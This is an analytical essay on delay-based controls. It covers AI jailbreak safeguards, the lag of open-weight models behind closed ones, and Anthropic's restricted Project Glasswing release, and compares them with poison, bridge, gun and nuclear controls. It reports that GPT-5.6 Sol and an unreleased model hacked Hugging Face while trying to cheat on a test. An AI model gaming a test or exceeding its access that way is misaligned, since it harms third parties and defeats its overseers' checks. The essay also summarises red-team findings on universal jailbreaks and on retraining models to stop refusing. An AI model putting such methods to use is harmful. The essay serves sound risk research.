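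More capable models don't seem to have better safeguards automatically. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

### Results from 2026

In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. UK AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their release in July. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts during testing, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked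 to fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under the best attack, compared with 83.6% without the attack. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after further fixes. This shows that OpenAI can repair a weakness it knows about, but it is much weaker evidence about how the safeguards would handle weaknesses OpenAI has not yet found.

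*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures safeguards in money instead of time. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

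FAR.AI's and UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol may look inconsistent because the two teams used different methods. FAR.AI combined known types of attack and assumed little effort or skill, while UK AISI used experts with inside information. The $14,000 is therefore an estimate for one kind of search, and a skilled attacker might need much less. Even $14,000 is within reach of Clymer and colleagues' "novice", who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

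OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including ones from human testers trying to break it. But developers and outsiders don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

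### Turning hours into risk

Seven hours is a long time to spend on a password and a short time to spend on a weapon. Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that converts the time safeguards cost into an estimate of harm. Uplift is the extra risk that an AI model adds to what people could already do without it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts estimate a, the number of attempts a year, and D, the expected harm if one succeeds. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
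2. They estimate how long people are willing to keep trying, as a probability distribution f(t).
3. They estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person puts in time t. There is one curve for people with no AI model, p_none, and a higher one for people with an unprotected model, p_pre.
4. Testers measure E(k), the total time a person loses to safeguards in getting k requests answered. With an unprotected model, someone who makes Q requests a day reaches request k after k/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes k/Q + E(k) days. This gives a third curve, p_post, in which p_post(k/Q + E(k)) = p_pre(k/Q).
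5. The risk in each case is the number of attempts, times the harm per success, times the average chance of success across everyone's willingness to keep trying.

The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model:

uplift = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt − aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The published equation for the second term uses p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a mistake, because the term is defined using the curve with no AI model. With p_pre, the uplift could never exceed zero, and any safeguard that slowed attackers would make the model look better than having no model.

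The model assumes that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious versions of them. They call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", which is fair, since nobody has good data on how long people keep trying to build a weapon.

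### A worked example

Suppose an attempt needs 60 days of work with an unprotected model. Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the same fraction of those still trying gives up each day. About 37% of people would last the 60 days.

If safeguards add another 60 days, only 13.5% of attempts will last long enough, so the number carried through falls by 63%. If they add a one-time delay of seven hours, the number falls by about 0.5%, or 1.4% if the 60 days are counted as eight-hour working days. A 40-fold increase in the time it takes to break a model can therefore leave the risk almost unchanged.

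This is the formula from the first section in another form. A mean of 60 days corresponds to a half-life of intent of about 42 days, and the delay is the time lost to safeguards.

To calculate the uplift, we also need to know what people could do without the model. Suppose the same project would then take 180 days, which 5% of people would be willing to spend. The unprotected model raises the share who carry an attempt through from 5% to 37%, and the safeguards lower it to 13.5%. This cuts the total risk by 63% and the uplift, which is the increase above 5%, by 73%. Safeguards that added more than 120 days would bring no further benefit, because working without the model would then be faster.

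As in the first section, a delay is less effective if some people are much more patient than others. If half of the people have a mean patience of 10 days and the other half 110, the overall mean is still 60, but the same safeguards cut completed attempts by 42% instead of 63%.

The example also assumes that everyone uses the protected model. FAR.AI argues that attackers will probably try other models if one refuses. If half of the people who would have finished could do the same work just as quickly with a badly defended model, the 63% cut would shrink to about 32%. Those people belong in the leak share, which a developer can't reduce by improving its own safeguards.

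### One hard break or many small ones

A safeguard that takes seven hours to break can matter a lot if the attacker has to break it repeatedly. The table uses the same example and varies how often an attacker needs a new break during the 60 days of work.

| Seven-hour breaks needed | Cut in completed attempts, 24-hour days | Cut in completed attempts, eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
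| 6, one for every ten days of work | 3% | 8% |
| 60, one for every day of work | 25% | 58% |

OpenAI relies on this reasoning. It worries less about a single harmful answer on biology because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with problems as they arise, so frequent refusals or bans would hinder them. For cyber misuse, it says that serious help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the effort required would rise exponentially if each one needed its own jailbreak.

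That last claim is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. About one attacker in 200 would get through all 50 without a failure. But an attacker who can retry a failed step would need about 56 tries on average. Bans matter because they make retrying slower. If getting a new account took 12 days, five bans would add the 60 days that cut completed attempts by 63%.

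Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the delay from bans separately, since a team that keeps losing its accounts can't do much testing. In the main test, the developer leaves testers' accounts open, but whenever it would have banned them, it tells them so and adds time to their scores. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

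A novice would spend more than seven hours on the first break, but would have to be nearly 70 times slower than the UK AISI expert for a single break to take 60 working days. That is possible, but a novice could also wait for somebody else to find a break and copy it.

### When a break gets out

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort. Only the expert who found it has to spend the seven hours, and that expert may not want to harm anybody. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers pay for reports of jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

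After that, the safeguards depend on how quickly the developer fixes the weakness. In the worked example, suppose safeguards double the time the work takes, and a shared break removes them entirely for everyone until the developer fixes it. The table shows how many extra attempts people would complete, as a percentage of the number in a normal year.

| Time until repair | Extra completed attempts |
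|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% |
| 1 week | 4% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| 60 days | 35% |

With no repair, the rate of completed attempts would eventually settle at 2.7 times normal. Fast repair therefore helps far more in this example than making the first break take seven hours. But it wouldn't help if people could ask all their questions in one afternoon and save the answers. Clymer and colleagues assume that people can use only a few answers a day before they have to do other work. That seems reasonable for a long laboratory project, where problems come up one at a time, but less reasonable for a harm that depends mainly on information.

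Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. People begin their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues as fast as they could with an unprotected model. The risk climbs and then levels off at a higher rate. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit.

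They assume that a developer can correct the problem within one month of identifying it, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. That leaves it about two months to notice the failure. They therefore want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use, with testers searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as an attacker would.

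Neither figure is a finding about real models. The paper calls the one month arbitrary, and the three months depend on how far below the limit the risk started. In the worked example above, completed attempts double immediately because everyone close to finishing starts working twice as fast. A developer whose limit was less than double the normal risk would exceed that limit on the first day.

The approach also fails for harms that take only days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for such harms and leave the problem open. The problem may be most serious for cyberattacks, since an AI agent can work through hundreds of steps much faster than a person can grow anything in a laboratory.

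### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards don't work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can cheaply retrain such a model to stop refusing, and they can switch off any classifiers. The developer can't ban them or fix a weakness in copies they already have. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

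One safeguard is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from the training data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on tests that stand in for knowledge of biological threats. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by retraining the models on papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk.

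The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Earlier methods, which add safeguards after training, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. That is perhaps a 200-fold improvement, though the number of steps is only a rough guide to the resources an attacker would need. Filtering affects only what the model has learned, so it can't stop a user from giving the model a document containing the filtered information.

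The evidence is weaker for models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers also filter out data on dangerous pathogens. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Princeton CITP's summary of the research in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), reports that harmful knowledge may remain in a filtered DNA model and that people can recover it with common techniques. In October 2026 UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the effect might not survive retraining.

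Even strong resistance to retraining has to be overcome only once if the result is shared. Suppose a skilled group takes 60 days to restore what the filter removed. Everyone else still faces the same 60 days unless the group posts the altered model online. After that, others need only the time to download it, and the original developer cannot take it back.

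## Restricted release of AI models and the time before others catch up

A developer can also release a dangerous model only to organisations it trusts. Most attackers then can't use the model, however good they are at getting past safeguards. But rival developers are usually only months behind, and some of them let anyone download their models. Restricted release therefore gives defenders a limited amount of time, which helps mainly if they use it.

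### Toner's argument against permanent denial

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't permanently keep a dangerous AI capability from people who would misuse it. She points out that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it drops quickly. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, puts that gap at a year or less.

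Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target applies to the most advanced systems at any given time, for example by limiting who can train them. Few organisations can afford to train such systems, so a government has few to watch. A fixed-capability target applies to any system with a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Hardly anyone can build such a system at first, but doing so gets cheaper every year, until enforcing the limit would mean watching ordinary computers. Chip export controls can help with frontier targets, but they are useless for a fixed-capability target once someone can reach it with eight chips in a basement.

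Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned enough soil. She says nuclear technology fortunately didn't develop that way, though Kemp's history of centrifuges suggests that enrichment did get easier.

Her alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to build defences. Developers can lengthen this period by holding back open releases, and better forecasts let people start preparing before the capability exists. Her examples of defences include training the operators of power grids and other vital systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. In the first section's formula, these measures all lower h(d), the harm per success after the delay.

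Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough, since several threats could arrive at once or the defences could take longer to build than the buffer lasts. She also limits the argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep malicious people from ever getting AI that could cause a catastrophe. She summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that make models less useful to attackers.

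Both sides agree that some people would attempt such attacks and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. The best argument for nonproliferation is that some harms may have no good defence. A software company can usually fix a flaw once it knows about it, but six months of warning might do little against a new engineered disease. In that case h(d) stays close to 1, and a temporary delay mostly postpones the attack. Permanently denying access would then justify large sacrifices, if it were possible.

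Toner thinks it isn't, and that attempts to enforce it would become steadily more intrusive. I think she's right about capabilities that run on cheap hardware, but that doesn't solve the problem of harms that people can't prepare for.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt.

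### How quickly the cost falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

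The cost of a particular task can fall much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

The table applies these rates to a task that costs $1 million today. The last column shows how long the cost would take to fall below $30,000, the budget limit for Clymer and colleagues' novice.

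| Fall in cost per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $200,000 | $40,000 | 26 months |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $10,000 | 18 months |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 | 16 months |

These costs are for running models, including closed ones that still have their safeguards. They suggest how soon people could afford a dangerous capability, but not how soon they could get it without restrictions. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a better guide to that.

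### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

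The table sets this beside Epoch's estimates.

| Published | Ability tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| Mid-2026, UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The tests cover different abilities, so the rising numbers don't show that the gap is growing. UK AISI's own measurements suggest that it is shrinking, since the institute had found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

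For its general estimate in May, Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day in the first five months of 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model that scores lower in 19 out of 20 samples can still count as level. If Epoch had required a higher overall score, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months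 earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi was at least five months behind under the strict rule, but it might count as level under the generous one.

Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. Suppose a developer gives a model to defenders in January and sells it to the public in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the defenders had seven. Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public tests. UK AISI's estimate of the lag is slightly biased towards being too long, since its testers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models.

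An average lag may also be a poor guide to how soon others will match the next big advance. UK AISI says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Once open-weight models catch up, they can be far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 a task for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

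### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump, could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) names Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business among these organisations. Anthropic later said it was adding roughly 150 more.

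Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

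Public disclosures of serious flaws have also risen. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major organisations together disclosed about 2,500 in July 2026, five times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos. Some of that increase may reflect more people looking for flaws.

Anthropic may not have kept full control of the model. The *Global AI Incident Tracker* lists reports that outsiders got access through a contractor and a vendor's test environment, and that Anthropic was investigating. The tracker repeats alarming claims with little evidence, so these reports are best treated as unconfirmed. If they are true, the restricted release did not delay those few outsiders.

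Every extra partner adds another possible leak. If each of 50 organisations had a 1 in 1,000 chance every month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in seven months would be about 30%. With 200 organisations, it would be about 75%. Anthropic can at least cut off an outsider who is using a model on its servers, which it couldn't do if someone stole the weights.

### When others got comparable models

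By one measure, the partners had only a short lead over the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed. But attackers still had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Only Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers could use Mythos 5.

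Three days later, the US government barred non-citizens from using either model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak.

The open-weight models took longer. In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 had matched the cyber capability that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, around when Mythos Preview appeared. That doesn't prove GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, which outsiders had little chance to test. But the two were comparable on at least one dangerous skill, turning newly published security fixes into working attacks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in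 which Mythos did this. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had done it with fixes for Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. For that skill, the adaptation buffer seems to have lasted six or seven months.

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, customers who show that they do legitimate security work face fewer restrictions on cyber requests, while everyone else uses the model with its normal safeguards. Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for its public models. These schemes can reach many more defenders than a release limited to chosen partners. But an attacker can try to pass the identity check or break the public version's safeguards, whereas under Glasswing there was no public version of Mythos Preview to attack.

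### Whether attacks followed

No obvious wave of attacks has reached the public so far. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The June poll came after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so comparing the two polls would miss any earlier rise. People also don't always know when someone has attacked a company that holds their data.

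*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks that used AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in 2025 and 27 in 2024. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. The number had tripled the year before, so these yearly totals don't show that growth sped up after April. The attacks may be getting more serious, though. AI carried out part of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, compared with 13 in 2025. The list covers only published reports, so greater press interest would also raise the count.

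24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a more alarming estimate from a social media post, that the annual rate rose from 3,500 incidents to almost 10,000. The article doesn't define an incident, so the estimate deserves little weight.

In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running. They combined at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI. Restricting who can use a model does not prevent this kind of accident, because it happens during the developer's own testing.

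Glasswing may partly explain the lack of a visible wave of attacks, but there is no good way to tell how much. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new tools, or may be using them in ways nobody has noticed yet.

### Whether defenders used the time

Defenders used the time to find flaws, but they fixed them much more slowly. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. By 2 November, they had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The later figures include less serious flaws and flaws found by other Claude models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

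Even if all 629 fixes came in the seven months after April, maintainers were fixing only about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 would take about four years, compared with a cyber lag of six or seven months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports were recent, some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. But these figures also leave out part of the backlog, because reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found.

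Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a fix, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Organisations that employ their own engineers can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

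A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Axios notes that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't patched, and that security teams often have to test a patch first or shut systems down to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes one flaw that attackers used within 10 hours of disclosure and another that they used within 20. Anthropic found that even its public models could turn fixes into attacks with their safeguards switched off, though less often than Mythos Preview could.

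The next table shows how repair speed and lead time combine. It assumes that people repair a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each month, and it counts a flaw as repaired only when users have installed the fix.

| Time to repair half of the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 24 months | 89% | 82% |

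On these assumptions, repairing flaws twice as fast helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. If repairs are very slow, a few more months of lead make little difference.

### Wider access for defenders

Fifty companies can't protect everyone. A hospital or water company may run old software that no partner maintains, and it can't use a restricted model to check its own systems. Wider access would let more organisations look for weaknesses and write their own fixes. Volunteers would benefit less if they only received more reports, so they would also need help writing and testing fixes.

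Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's models were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Toner similarly thinks using the newest models to block attacks from older ones will work only to some extent and in some cases.

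Wider access helps defenders only if it speeds up repairs more than it shortens their lead. Suppose restricted access gives defenders seven months, and they need 24 months to repair half of the flaws. Then 82% of the flaws are still open when attackers catch up. Now suppose wider access cuts the lead to four months because the model leaks or rivals copy it sooner. If repairs also become twice as fast, 79% of the flaws are still open, which is only slightly better. If repairs become four times as fast, 63% are. If they become only a quarter faster, 87% are, which is worse than under restricted access.

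## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eight kinds of leaky control, from poison restrictions to the restricted release of AI models.

| Control | Who is delayed | Length of delay | Main leak | How long intent lasts | Ease of switching | What others did with the time | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison restrictions | People in a suicidal crisis | Permanent for bans, 10–15 minutes for locked charcoal | Other products and methods | Often hours | Depends on the substitute | Little | Suicides down a third in England and Wales, 14% below trend in Sri Lanka | Good for bans, weak for locked cabinets |
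| Bridge barriers | People who go to one site | Permanent at that site | Other sites and methods | Often hours, sometimes longer | Looks easy, but few seem to do it | Staff stepped in at the bridge | Site deaths down 91%, total unclear | Strong for the site, weak for the total |
| Gun waiting periods | Buyers at licensed dealers | 3–14 days | Guns already at home, private sales | Hours to days in many suicides | Easier near a state border | Finished some background checks | Gun suicides down about 3–7% | Moderate |
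| Nuclear supply controls | Governments seeking a bomb | Years, number disputed | Smuggling, home-made equipment | Often decades | Hard for weak institutions | Negotiated with Libya, waived sanctions on Pakistan | 3 of 10 later projects got a bomb, against 7 of 7 earlier ones | Weak |
| Measures against Iran | One government | Months to perhaps two years each | Iran's own expertise | Decades for enrichment | Moderate | Reached a deal, then lost it | No known bomb, but breakout time fell below a week | Weak |
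| Chip export controls | Chinese AI developers | Probably months | Smuggling, rented chips | Indefinite | Hard, because local chips are slower | American developers stayed ahead | China has about 10% of new AI computing | Weak |
| AI model safeguards | People misusing a hosted model | Minutes to hours for experts | Shared jailbreaks, other models | Unknown | Easy if another model will do | Developers fixed known jailbreaks | One break took 7 hours instead of 10 minutes | Fair on time, none on harm |
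| Restricted AI release | Attackers without access | About 4–7 months | Rival and open-weight models | Unknown | Easy once rivals catch up | Found many flaws, fixed far fewer | No visible wave of attacks | Weak |

The effects are measured in different units, so they can't be used to rank the controls. But the evidence gets weaker as the potential harm gets larger. Researchers can count thousands of suicides before and after a ban, while Hymans found only ten nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970.

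Some delays might prevent more harm than others because intent fades quickly, the alternatives are more difficult or less harmful, someone acts during the wait, or the control covers most routes.

### Intent that fades quickly

Gun waiting periods are the best evidence for this explanation, because they only make the buyer wait for the gun. Gun suicides fell by a few per cent, even though the wait probably delays only a small share of the people who would have died.

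The Sri Lankan trial of lockable pesticide boxes is harder to fit with the other cases. Pesticide self-poisoning in Sri Lanka is often impulsive, so even a small obstacle should have helped, but the boxes produced no clear reduction. Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, randomly assigned 180 villages to receive boxes for farming households or to carry on as usual. Over three years there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with boxes and 641 in the others. The adjusted rate was 7% lower with boxes, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 8% higher.

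The boxes may have delayed hardly anyone. Pearson and colleagues note that households tend to lock them less over time and struggle to hide the key from the people at risk. A box can also lead farmers to keep pesticides at home that they would otherwise have left in the field. So even when suicidal intent is brief, a barrier doesn't help unless it delays the person in crisis.

Imperfect barriers can help even when intent lasts. Governments can want a bomb for decades, yet most of the later nuclear projects failed, probably partly because of supply controls.

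### Alternatives that are costly or less harmful

Sri Lanka's bans on three highly toxic pesticides between 2008 and 2011 fit this explanation well. Noghrehchi and colleagues found that a growing share of self-poisoning patients had taken something other than a pesticide. They also found that the proportion of all self-poisoning patients who died fell from 6.5% to 1.7%. Part of that fall continued an earlier trend, but the proportion also dropped sharply when the bans took effect.

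The same control can have different results for different people. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* covers England and Wales from 1987 to 1998, when catalytic converters were making exhaust less toxic. Suicides by this method fell in every age and sex group, and so did the overall suicide rate. But the overall rate among young men and women did not change, because suicides by another method rose.

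The Golden Gate Bridge is harder to explain this way, because the alternatives there seem easy to reach and just as deadly. The Bay Bridge is close by and just as high, yet most of the people Seiden traced did not go on to die by suicide anywhere. Perhaps other places were unacceptable to them. But if we only learn that an alternative was unacceptable when people don't take it, we can't use the explanation to predict which barriers will work. It would be risky to assume that attackers are as attached to one AI model as some people are to one bridge.

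### Somebody who acts during the wait

In Project Glasswing, the extra time was worth much more to an organisation with the staff to use it. Different defenders had help from the same model over roughly the same months. Mozilla, which employs its own engineers, fixed the flaws it found in Firefox, while open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

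In the Hong Kong charcoal trial, by contrast, suicides fell even though nobody had arranged for anyone to step in. Having to ask a shop assistant for the charcoal may have helped, but delay can apparently prevent harm even when nobody has planned to use it.

In Iran's case, other governments did use the time, but the gains did not last. The 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb, and that margin was gone within a few years of the United States withdrawing. Unlike a software fix, which usually keeps working once users install it, an agreement works only while governments keep to it, and Iran was still interested in enrichment after this one broke down.

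### A control that covers most routes

Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963, and the total number of suicides fell by about a third as the gas supply became safer. A barrier on a single bridge blocks part of a method that may account for only 5% of suicides, and its effect on the total is too small to detect.

Scotland does not fit this explanation well, because gas accounted for an even larger share of suicides there but the total fell by only a tenth. Waiting periods fit it poorly for the opposite reason. They probably miss about 95% of the people who would die by gun suicide, yet a national waiting period might still prevent hundreds of deaths a year. Coverage limits how much harm a control can prevent, but a control with low coverage can still be worthwhile if it is cheap and the problem is large.

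Coverage also means less when people can share a way past a barrier. A published jailbreak makes it easier for others to get through, as A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology did, but a gun buyer who gets round a waiting period doesn't help the next buyer do the same.

No single explanation fits all eight cases, partly because the explanations cover different things. Coverage and the available alternatives determine how many people a control delays and how much harm the rest do. Fading intent and outside action determine whether the delay achieves anything. A control that only delays people works only if it holds some of them up and their intent fades or others act in the meantime. In Sri Lanka, intent was often brief, but the boxes seem to have delayed almost nobody. In Pakistan, the controls probably slowed the programme, but the government stayed determined and other governments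 made little use of the delay. Nobody can wait out a permanent ban, so its result depends mostly on the alternatives.

### How often blocked offenders move elsewhere

Crime research provides an outside check on how often people switch. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. Researchers found displacement in 26% of their tests, the figure cited earlier. In 27% of tests, crime also fell in places or ways that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved to other places, on average, than the measure prevented.

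Newer reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) examined 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime places and found that benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area (diffusion) than crime was to move there (displacement). *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that displacement was also uncommon in studies of larger areas. CREST reports signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies where researchers looked for it, though they may have looked mainly where they expected to find it.

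A very large experiment in Bogotá gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) estimated modest falls in crime on the treated streets, but crime seemed to move nearby. The study could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2%. It covered only one city, but few earlier studies could have detected a small increase in crime spread across many neighbouring streets.

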